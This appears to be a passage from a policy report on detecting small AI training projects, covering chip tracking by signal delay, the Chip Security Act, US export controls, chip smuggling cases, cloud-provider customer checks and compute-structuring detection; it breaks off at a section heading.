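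chance = 1 − (1 − share inspected)^(number missing)

If inspectors check 1% of chips and 1,000 are missing, they are almost certain to find at least one missing. If sixteen are missing, the chance is 15%, and they would have to check about 17% of all registered chips to raise it to 95%. Even then, they would learn only who last had the missing chip. Clerical errors would produce gaps of the same size, so most of the small gaps inspectors investigated would probably be mistakes.

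Parts of such a system exist or are planned. Suppliers who use one exemption in the November rule must send the Commerce Department monthly reports listing each sale's parties, their ultimate parent companies, and the destination, product, quantity and date. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Neither measure tracks individual chips as they change owners.

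### How signal delay limits where a chip can be

Location verification tests a claim about where a chip is. The chip holds a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip returns it with a signature that only that key can produce, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to make the trip twice, so

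greatest possible distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 km away. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 600 km, but mainland China is more than 1,500 km from Singapore. The response time therefore rules out mainland China without revealing the chip's exact position. If several servers repeat the test, the chip must be in the area where their ranges overlap.

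Busy lines, indirect cable routes and slow computers can all delay a chip's answer, which widens the circle where the chip could be, but no signal can arrive sooner than physics allows. A quick answer is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, provided its key is safe. A slow answer is weak evidence of anything, and an authority that treated every slow answer as smuggling would accuse many innocent owners. A disconnected chip gives no answer, so someone has to inspect it in person. The authority also needs servers within a few hundred kilometres of the chips it wants to check.

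The method is good at distinguishing Singapore from Shanghai, but it usually can't distinguish one building in Singapore from another, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing. A small group that buys sixteen chips for an address in Singapore and runs them there would pass every test, whatever it was training.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal for tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). It was still pending on 4 December, when lawmakers hoped to act before the end of the year. The chairmen of three House committees had asked Congress to include it in the annual defence bill, according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026).

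Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text of the bill, which would require the Commerce Secretary to mandate a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment on any covered chip that a seller exports or transfers abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. The quoted clause sets no minimum order, so it would cover even a foreign buyer's order of eight chips, but it would not cover chips that never leave the United States.

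How well the act would cover small buyers depends on the mechanism the Commerce Department chooses. The options include audits at the buyer's premises, statements by the company and location checks based on signal delay. An audit of sixteen chips takes nearly as much travel and paperwork as an audit of several hundred, so a department with a limited number of inspectors will visit the large sites. A company's own statement costs almost nothing, but it is nearly worthless if the company is dishonest. Signal checks are the only option that doesn't rely on the company's word and still has a low cost per chip for small buyers. But the committee's version does not require manufacturers to add location tracking or a remote off switch, ZDNet Korea reports, and it lets existing commercial security practices count as a mechanism. The Secretary could also waive some requirements to protect American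 competitiveness.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman argues that it should require random or short-notice ones, because an owner with time to prepare can move whatever the inspectors are looking for. The objection is sound, and arms inspectors have long held the same view.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.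 The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that after Huang testified to House members in December, one committee chairman said Huang had moderated his opposition to anti-smuggling legislation. The private assurance is second-hand, but it is more believable than the association's doubts, since Nvidia had no obvious reason to tell a supporter of the bill that tracking was feasible if it wasn't.

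### American export controls in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American controls, which work mainly by country and ownership. Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any buyer in about 45 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also need one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran, even if the company operates elsewhere. In guidance dated 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters to keep applying for licences to supply such companies.

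In January, BIS began judging licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The change covers Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and caps sales to China at half the volume shipped to American customers, according to the equipment vendor Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Many in Congress dislike the change. The same month, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require a licence for chips above one performance level and ban sales to countries of concern of chips above a higher one, Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports. The bill was also pending in December.

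The second step, the November rule, took effect on the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that need licences, because BIS considers smuggling through them unusually likely. Buyers there with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier files the monthly reports. The rule also restricts foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies and others from embargoed countries. It is an interim rule, open for comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

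Export controls do not affect a sale inside the United States, because nothing leaves the country. A French or Canadian start-up does not normally need an American licence to buy chips either, unless its parent company is in an embargoed country or the seller knows of a prohibited use. The controls concern where chips go and who owns the buyer, so a small project in Texas or Lyon that should worry an oversight body would look like any other customer under these rules.

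### How the rules treat small orders

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 15,840 TPP.

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It let a group of close allies buy freely, barred the embargoed countries, and gave most other countries a quota. The basic quota was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) per country, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Small orders did not count towards the quota. Under BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP in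 a calendar year without a licence. An H100 has a TPP of 15,840, so the limit was about 1,700 H100s, which matches the figure in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

The exception's limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a firm couldn't multiply its allowance through subsidiaries, and it covered shipments from all exporters together. A BIS notice to exporters, *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, explains that nobody could use the exception to sell through a distributor. The buyer had to certify in advance that it was within the limit and would not pass the chips to a prohibited user. The exporter had to send BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days and notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. BIS would therefore have had a record of small foreign purchases, though that record would have begun with the buyer's own certification.

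The notice called such quantities "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". That was true, but 1,700 H100s could still repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about seven weeks and reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under six months. A buyer could also have used the allowance again the following January. The table converts the main quantities into H100s and shows how long those chips would take to perform 10^24 FLOP at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier.

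| Limit | TPP | H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic national quota, AI Diffusion Rule | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 14 hours |
| Yearly allowance per buyer, AI Diffusion Rule | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 17 days |
| Computing power for companies from embargoed countries, November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 | 750 | 5½ weeks |
| Advance notice of a shipment, AI Diffusion Rule | 3,200,000 | 200 | 5 months |
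| Registration of a cluster, MIRI's draft treaty | 253,440 | 16 | 5 years |

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the November rule formally rescinded it and removed the exception for small orders. BIS has not replaced that exception with another general allowance. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that an earlier draft would have kept something similar, with faster approval for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each at least twice as fast as an H100. The Commerce Department withdrew that draft on 13 March 2026, according to CNA's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

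WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new limit of 12 million TPP is less than half the old allowance. But the new limit applies to the computing power that a foreign data centre provides to companies from embargoed countries, while the old allowance applied to chips delivered to a buyer.

Export controls reach small buyers unevenly. A Malaysian university that wants eight advanced chips now generally needs an American licence, just as a buyer of eight thousand does, but a group in a country outside the licensing list can buy either number with no licence or certificate. Where a licence is required, an official can review a small order before delivery, which the compute thresholds in state and EU law don't provide for. But the official sees a name, an address and a stated purpose, which won't reveal much about a new firm with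 no history. An official who also has many large Chinese-linked orders to review has little reason to spend a week on that firm's application.

### Smuggling on a large scale

Most small projects could buy their chips legally, so they wouldn't need a smuggler. Smuggling cases still show how much hardware can leave the legal trade before anyone notices.

Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an article on the Indian news site Mangalorean, the office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsors a bill on the subject, cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each. Those deals total at least $800 million, enough to buy about 26,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. The true number of chips may be lower because servers contain other expensive parts and smugglers charge for the risk.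 Rounds also has a reason to pick alarming figures, since he wants stricter enforcement.

In a larger case, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. The figure comes from Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of reporting by NBC. ZDNet Korea reports that one of the accused, a co-founder of Supermicro, then stepped down. At the 2025 price, $2.5 billion would buy at most 80,000 H100s, and sixteen chips would be one five-thousandth of that.

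In a November 2025 case, prosecutors accused three Chinese nationals of sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A year later, BIS put both countries on the licensing list. The sums and routes in these cases come from charges and congressional statements, and a court may find otherwise.

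Even the company that designed the chips can find it hard to check a delivery. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate that Nvidia had tried to inspect the shipments. Customers often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months before installing them, so Nvidia had to check boxed servers rather than installed ones, and Megaspeed blocked some of the inspections. Huang said his staff came to believe that Megaspeed was unwilling to have every box checked. Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. Nvidia says it has found no proof of smuggling, Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the Justice Department is investigating.

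A customer's refusal to open boxes is a useful signal, but this customer was large enough that Nvidia had reason to send people to look. No manufacturer will send a team to count two servers. Rounds's bill, which the Senate has passed, would also help more with large cases. It would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines the government collects, and a fine for sixteen chips is unlikely to be large enough to persuade many people to come forward.

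Small diversions do not always succeed. A few amateurs lack the experienced staff, willing buyers and money to absorb mistakes that a network moving billions of dollars' worth of servers has, and they could easily attract attention by accident. Still, an authority can lose track of thousands of chips, so it should not count on noticing a diversion of sixteen.

### Chips that the controls miss

Export licences and security mechanisms are easiest to apply to new chips. Large numbers of chips are already in use, and outside researchers cannot identify who owns some of them. The November rule applies to some of these, since a foreign data centre operator needs authorisation to begin using covered chips for restricted customers, even if it imported the chips legally years before. But that provision concerns large amounts of computing power and would not help an authority find two old servers in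 an office.

Second-hand sales will probably become a bigger problem as data centres replace their H100s with newer chips. The seller may be a liquidator or a failed start-up that has never handled an export licence. In countries on the licensing list, the rules also cover domestic transfers, at least on paper. In the United States, a domestic resale needs no licence and no report, so a registry would be the only systematic record of who bought the chips. It would have to start with a count of existing hardware, which would need owners' cooperation, because a registry of new chips alone would take years to cover most of the hardware that a small project might use.

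Consumer graphics cards are even harder to control. MIRI estimates that sixteen H100s have the same capacity as 48 to 160 gaming cards. Gaming cards have less memory and slower connections between them, so they are worse for training than this estimate implies, but they are good enough for many smaller jobs. Few politicians want to require licenses for them. Brian Mast, who sponsored the House bill with two performance levels, said that if the chips were only for video games, Huang could sell as many as he liked to anybody, and Mast himself should have no say in it. A rule that covered gaming cards would flag a huge number of gamers, designers and small studios for every worrying project it caught.

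Buyers can also look beyond American suppliers. The controls cover many foreign-made chips, because BIS claims authority over advanced chips made with American technology and over the servers that contain them. China is the main exception, since companies such as Huawei design AI chips that Chinese factories make, and the US government has little practical say over who buys them. Huang has long argued that American controls help these rivals. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the more Chinese chips reach other countries, the less US officials will learn about small buyers there from a registry or licences. This is mostly a future problem, because Chinese firms have trouble making enough chips for their own market.

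### Many small sites and a limit on memory

Rules that apply above a certain cluster size also have to address coordination between clusters, because the combined hardware of many small sites can exceed a training threshold.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which set a registration limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, already prohibited large unregistered networks of small sites. It counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, had connections between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over a network. Scher and colleagues chose that speed because almost no home or office internet connection reaches it. Enforcement was the weak point, because inspectors who found one small site would see a cluster below the limit and might not be able to show that it was part of a larger one.

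A MIRI researcher reviewed the research on training across many sites and built a simulator to estimate how efficient it would be. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises the results and proposes a second limit, based on memory. Owners would have to register a cluster if it exceeded either the first limit or 1,280 gigabytes of total chip memory, which is equivalent to sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

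Counting memory makes sense because it limits the size of model a site can train, and because chips of similar speed differ widely in how much they have. The H200 performs about as many operations per second as the H100 but has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. Sixteen H200s would need no registration under the original limit, which counts them as sixteen H100-equivalents, but would need it under the new one because they have 2,256 gigabytes in total. An inspector could check the total memory from the model numbers on the chips, without access to the software.

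MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites. Its claim that this closes the loophole seems too strong, because the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to untried scales, and doubling the cost would not necessarily stop a rich state. The increase in sites probably matters more. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks that somebody would talk or that an inspection of one site would lead to others. MIRI's argument also relies on the treaty's members having located most existing chips at the start, leaving few for an unregistered network.

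An operation of that size is far beyond the means of a low-resource actor. For a project with a single cluster, the memory limit would matter only if the cluster used chips with more memory than the H100, as most new chips have. The registry would then include some projects that the original rule left out, along with many university laboratories that were covered only because they had bought current chips.

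## Can cloud providers spot a small project among their customers?

A group that rents its chips never appears in a registry of chip owners. It opens an account with a cloud provider and pays by the hour to use the computers in the provider's data centres over the internet. Lawyers and officials call this arrangement "infrastructure as a service".

Renting often makes sense for a low-resource actor. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, assumed a price of $5 an hour for an H100. At that price, renting sixteen chips costs about $58,000 a month, and the provider houses, cools and repairs them. Buying them would cost roughly $500,000, which becomes cheaper than renting only after eight or nine months of continuous use. A run of 10^22 FLOP, the lowest threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, would cost about $35,000 on rented chips.

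Rental also gives an oversight body more information and more chances to intervene than a sale does. A chip seller may deal with a buyer only once, whereas a cloud provider meters every hour of use and can restrict access at any point. Heim and Egan argue that this allows more precise controls on the cloud than on the trade in physical chips.

### What providers already know

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists the information that cloud providers collect to run their business. They keep customers' names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses. Customers also tell them in advance which machines they want and for how long. Providers monitor energy use and network traffic to maintain their equipment, and some record how busy each chip is. They don't collect customers' code, data or training settings, because that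 would violate their privacy.

| Information | How much it reveals about a small customer |
|---|---|
| Name, address and payment details | A great deal if they are genuine, since investigators then have somebody to question |
| Chip type, number and hours | A reliable ceiling on training compute |
| Traffic in and out of the data centre | A weak hint about whether the customer is training a model or serving users |
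| Traffic between machines | Very little, since eight chips fit in one machine |
| Chip activity and power draw | That the chips are busy, but not why |
| Code and data | Nothing, because providers don't collect them |

Chip-hours are the most reliable of these. Customers rarely share an AI chip, so a bill for 10,000 H100-hours means the customer had enough compute for about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP of training at 40% utilisation. The customer may have used it for a hundred small experiments, or for no training at all, so the bill shows only the maximum size of a training run.

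Large customers also usually have to negotiate with the provider. Heim and Egan reported in 2023 that this was true of customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips, partly because chips were scarce. A customer who wants only 16 chips may never speak to an employee.

A provider could easily list every customer who used 10,000 chip-hours last month, but it would struggle to tell which of them to investigate. Its records are more useful to an investigator who already has a name from another source. This was part of the US government's original reason for wanting cloud providers to identify their customers. A 2021 executive order on cyberattacks cited the difficulty of getting information through legal process before somebody destroyed the evidence, according to Mondaq's *Cloud Services Compliance* (2024).

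### Proposals to make providers check their customers

Know-your-customer rules require sellers to verify who their customers are and, in some schemes, what the purchases are for. Banks have long been subject to them. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a version for AI in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) and summarised it in their comment to the Commerce Department that December.

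In this scheme, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings when the total reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of a compute threshold. At the threshold, the customer would have to pass an identity check or lose access. The provider would also ask a company to identify its key staff and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Providers would refuse service above the threshold to organisations on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign bodies that face special trade restrictions.

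The threshold was 10^26 operations, and Heim and Egan estimated that renting enough computing power to reach it would cost at least $350 million. Sixteen H100s would have to run for 250 years to trigger the first warning.

They also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on the amount of compute that providers were selling to each region. These figures would show a surge in Chinese demand, for example, but would not reveal individual small customers. If a country rented 10,000 H100s, a sixteen-chip project would account for 0.16% of the total.

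*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Fist and colleagues, proposed a broader role for providers. As Seferis and Fist summarise it, providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and sometimes enforce rules. The paper mainly proposed that providers report key facts about large workloads to each other or to a central regulator. Seferis and Fist say this has only partly happened.

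The Commerce Department's own proposal, from January 2024, would have reached much smaller customers. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign account holder. Mondaq notes that the proposal explicitly covered free trials, so it had no minimum purchase. If the customer was a company, the provider would have had to identify anyone who exercised substantial control over it or owned at least 25% of it. A second part would have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

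That proposal appears to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed it as not enacted in March 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the reports on training runs. The identity checks had a separate basis in the 2021 order.

Congress has considered extending export controls to the remote use of chips. BIS said in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would change that. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *Remote Access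 Security Act* defines remote access as access by a "foreign person" over a network to an item that American export law covers. The definition contains no minimum quantity, so the Commerce Department would presumably choose one. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported in November that the bill had not passed the Senate. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

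The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its November rule on foreign data centres without the Remote Access Security Act, which it had asked Congress to pass. Because of that request, WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of the rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule, gives foreign data centres that already sold large amounts of compute to companies from embargoed countries 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

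The rule's threshold of about 750 H100s leaves out customers far larger than a low-resource actor. That many chips running all year would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train DeepSeek-V3 three times.

| Measure | Smallest rental it would cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Egan's scheme | 10^26 operations, or at least $350 million | Proposal |
| Commerce Department identity checks | Any foreign account, even a free trial | Proposed January 2024; not enacted as of March 2025 |
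| Remote Access Security Act | No minimum in the definition; foreign users only | Passed the House; not the Senate as of mid-November 2026 |
| BIS November rule | About 750 H100s abroad, for companies from embargoed countries | In force since 19 November 2026 |

None of these measures would make a provider check an American group that rents sixteen chips in the United States, because officials aimed them, like the chip controls, at large foreign customers. Checking smaller projects is technically feasible, since a billing system can count to 10^22 operations as easily as to 10^26.

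### Adding up workloads that customers have split

A reporting threshold gives customers a reason to stay below it. Compute structuring means splitting or disguising a workload so that no single part triggers a rule. Seferis and Fist consider splitting a workload into parts that run one after another, splitting it into parts that run at the same time and exchange updates, and disguising training as some other kind of work.

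They assume that fewer than ten providers can host the training of a frontier model, and that those providers can record the basic measurements for each job, know who their customers are, and report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about eighteen months, because a model that takes three years or more will be out of date when it is finished.

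The first of their two algorithms classifies individual jobs. It labels a job as training if the customer declares it as such, or if it exceeds thresholds for total operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. If a job exceeds only one or two of these thresholds, the algorithm labels it as potential training. For a reporting line of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the threshold for total operations at 10^24, so that the algorithm detects the parts of a divided run.

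The second algorithm adds up a customer's flagged jobs that follow one another, that run in parallel and exchange a lot of data, or that combine in both ways. If their total computation or combined speed is too high, it marks the customer for inspection. The speed threshold should be low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a 10^26 run over three years, that is about 2,600 H100s.

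Seferis and Fist argue that this would catch every kind of structuring they consider, with one exception. Dividing a run doesn't change how many operations it needs, and disguising it can add activity but can't remove the computation that training requires. This reasoning is sound, but they did not run the algorithms on real workloads, so they have no detection or false alarm rates. They would accept extra false alarms because they expect few companies to be large enough to need inspecting.

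The exception is training in which the separate parts hardly communicate. Experiments with four sites of eight chips each have cut communication by a factor of 500, on models of up to about a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist think even a thousandfold cut would leave detectable traffic in a frontier run, and that nobody has shown the method scales. They want governments to keep monitoring the research. That seems right, because their argument depends on how these experiments turn out.

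Detecting a project split across providers depends heavily on assumptions about identity and reporting. The second algorithm starts with a customer's identity and adds up that customer's jobs. If two providers don't share reports, or don't realise that two accounts belong to the same people, each sees only its own part of the project. Seferis and Fist say that providers already have to verify identities, but the Commerce Department proposed such a duty in 2024, which suggests that it didn't already apply to everyone. They recognise that sharing reports between the United States, Europe and China is mainly a political problem.

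Heim and Egan suggest a partial solution called private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find which names appear on both customer lists without revealing the rest. A provider would learn only that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere. The method compares the names customers gave, so it still needs good identity checks.

Small projects mostly have no need for structuring, because they are already below the thresholds. Sixteen H100s have less than a hundredth of the computing speed that would mark a customer for inspection, and they would have to run for five years to reach even the 10^24 threshold. The first algorithm might flag a customer using them because of the fast connection between its two machines, but the second would then clear it.

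The assumption about time also fits large developers better, since a three-year delay protects less against harms that need only a fixed level of capability. Seferis and Fist acknowledge the related problem that people can cheaply remove the safety training from an open-weight model. They considered this mainly a concern for future models because current ones were arguably safe, but that argument gets weaker each time a company releases a stronger model.

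### How banks handle split payments

The word "structuring" comes from finance. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and anyone who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime, even if they earned the money honestly. Banks must also add up a person's cash deposits each day and report suspicious activity at lower amounts, so the authorities have several chances to notice someone who keeps each deposit just below $10,000.

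An equivalent offence for compute would require a reporting duty, and providers in the United States have no general duty to report their domestic customers' training runs. The offence would also be harder to prove. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 every other day looks suspicious, but AI developers routinely stop a run, save it and resume it later, and many use more than one provider because of price or availability. A prosecutor would therefore need messages or witnesses to show that the customer meant to avoid a report.

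Such an offence can also hurt harmless people, as the cash rules did. American tax officials used them to seize money from small businesses whose cash was legal, until Congress restricted the practice in 2019. A compute offence with a threshold near 10^22 FLOP could cause the same trouble for start-ups and university groups. At 10^26, both the risk and any benefit for detecting small projects would be much smaller.

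### Telling training from other uses

An oversight body would like to know both how many chips a customer has and what they are used for. Workload classification is an attempt to infer their use from the outside, mainly by distinguishing training from inference (running a finished model) and from uses unrelated to AI.

Heim and Egan list several signs that distinguish training from inference. Training needs many chips with fast connections between them, and most of its traffic stays inside the cluster. Inference for the public sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses, and demand often drops at night. Training runs are interrupted too, but not in a daily pattern.

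These signs are plausible for the runs Heim and Egan had in mind. They estimated that a 10^26 run would need at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days, and they expected a provider to notice a customer of that size without special analysis. They describe their work on indicators as early research.

Most of the signs get weaker as the job gets smaller. A job that runs on eight chips in one server doesn't need to exchange data with other machines, so network traffic can't reveal much. A model that five colleagues use produces hardly any outside traffic, and a chemist's overnight simulation may keep the chips as busy as training would.

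Seferis and Fist point to earlier attempts to classify computing jobs using public records from Google's clusters and a computing centre at MIT. They warn that these records don't represent frontier training and call for more research. A university's records may be a fairer test for small projects, but its users have no reason to disguise their work, so the measured accuracy would probably be too high. A regulator who wanted to use classification on small customers should first ask for a trial on ordinary commercial accounts that reports the share of harmless jobs wrongly flagged.

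Providers may eventually get more detailed evidence. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that chip makers would need two to four years to add hardware that could prove what code a customer ran without revealing the code to the provider. This could show whether a job was training, but the provider still wouldn't know whether the job was worrying, because most customers who post-train a downloaded model are improving a chatbot for their business or doing research for a thesis.

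### Resellers and small providers

The assumption that fewer than ten providers matter is wrong for small projects. Any company with two suitable servers can host sixteen chips. There are many such companies, and the smaller ones may have no compliance staff.

A reseller rents capacity from a large provider and rents it out again, so the provider sees a single busy account and may know nothing about the people who use it. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal addressed this by treating American resellers as providers and requiring foreign ones to check their own customers. The November rule also covers access through intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may therefore need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask.

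Online markets where people rent out their spare machines are harder still to monitor. A machine's owner may know only the customer's username, while the market's operator has the payment details but may not be able to measure what the machine does. An authority would have to put the duty on the operator, which at least has one account for each customer. If no company runs the market, the duty would have to fall on each machine's owner, and no provider-based scheme handles that case well.

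Foreign providers are outside a regulator's direct reach, but they often need American chips, so the November rule reaches them through their chip suppliers. Suppliers are expected to keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers, The National Law Review reports. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, according to WilmerHale. Under a condition of its own, Nvidia no longer sells AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, NDTV Profit reports.

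At present, the same pressure makes foreign providers look only for Chinese ownership and large volumes, though it could in principle make them check small customers too.

### Cost, privacy and competition

Providers and their lawyers objected that the 2024 proposal was too broad. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* points out that the proposal covered services such as domain name resolution, which isn't used to train models. Providers would also have faced audits, government approval of their programmes for checking customers, and civil and criminal penalties.

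Heim and Egan reply that a scheme can avoid most of this burden if it covers only AI chips and the largest customers. They cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion on checking customers in 2022, though the figure appears to cover all the firms' work against financial crime. Their answer on cost depends on leaving out smaller customers, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to check them.

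A lower threshold need not be too expensive, however. Suppose a proper identity check costs $100. That is 0.3% of the $35,000 bill for a 10^22 run, but a third of the bill for a student who spends $300. A rule could require providers to collect basic identity records, most of which they already hold, from everyone who rents AI chips. Customers who spend above some amount would also go through a fuller check that asks about their purpose. Customers can lie about their purpose, and Heim and Egan warn that providers would struggle to verify the answers. The question would mainly help honest customers explain themselves, and give investigators a statement to compare with later evidence.

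Privacy is a stronger objection. Developers keep valuable code and data in the cloud, and some providers sell "confidential" computing that technically prevents them from seeing a customer's work. Heim and Egan therefore rely on billing and the type of cluster, which a provider knows without inspecting the work. This still identifies the customer, and a threshold of 10^22 FLOP would put many harmless researchers on a government list. Providers could instead keep the records themselves and release them only when an authority had legal grounds to ask about a particular customer. The authority could then no longer search the records for unknown projects, though a search of mostly harmless accounts would be unlikely to find many.

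Finally, strict American rules might drive customers to providers in other countries, which would hurt American firms and leave officials knowing less. Because of this risk, Heim and Egan advised against a blanket ban on customers from any country. They wanted the United States to agree on common checks with places that have many data centres, such as the European Union, Japan and Singapore. Small customers make such an agreement more important because they can leave easily. A group that needs sixteen chips can copy its files to another country's provider and start again the same day, while a developer that needs 48,000 connected chips has few providers to choose from.

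## How small a computing site can be found from outside?

A project that runs its own chips on its own premises has no cloud provider to measure its use. If it bought the chips second-hand, or before any registry existed, there may be no sales record either. An authority then has to look for the building. Data centres use a great deal of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so researchers can find many of the large ones in satellite images. But the heat from a site that a low-resource actor could afford looks much like the heat from a shop or a small office.

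### Why the search for hidden chips fails first

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask at what project size each part of an international AI agreement would stop working. They divide enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must make sure nobody uses monitored chips for banned work. Authorities must bring every newly made chip into a monitored facility and find the existing chips that are outside one.

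Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to become impossible before the other tasks do as the compute needed for a violation falls. Smaller sites show weaker outward signs and resemble more of the buildings around them, and governments have no fallback if the search fails. Inspecting regulated facilities also gets more expensive, because more of them come under the rules, but inspectors still check each chip in the same way and can cut the power to a whole facility as a last resort. New chips come from so few factories that governments could, in the worst case, halt production.

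Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments controlled all new chips, they would have to search only once, when the agreement began. That is too hopeful for small projects. They concede that stealing chips in transit gets easier when a violator needs fewer of them, and spot checks of registered chips would probably fail to notice that sixteen were gone. Some chips would keep leaking out, so the search would have to continue. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards and any legal or commercial obstacles to enforcement.

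### From 100,000 chips down to 100

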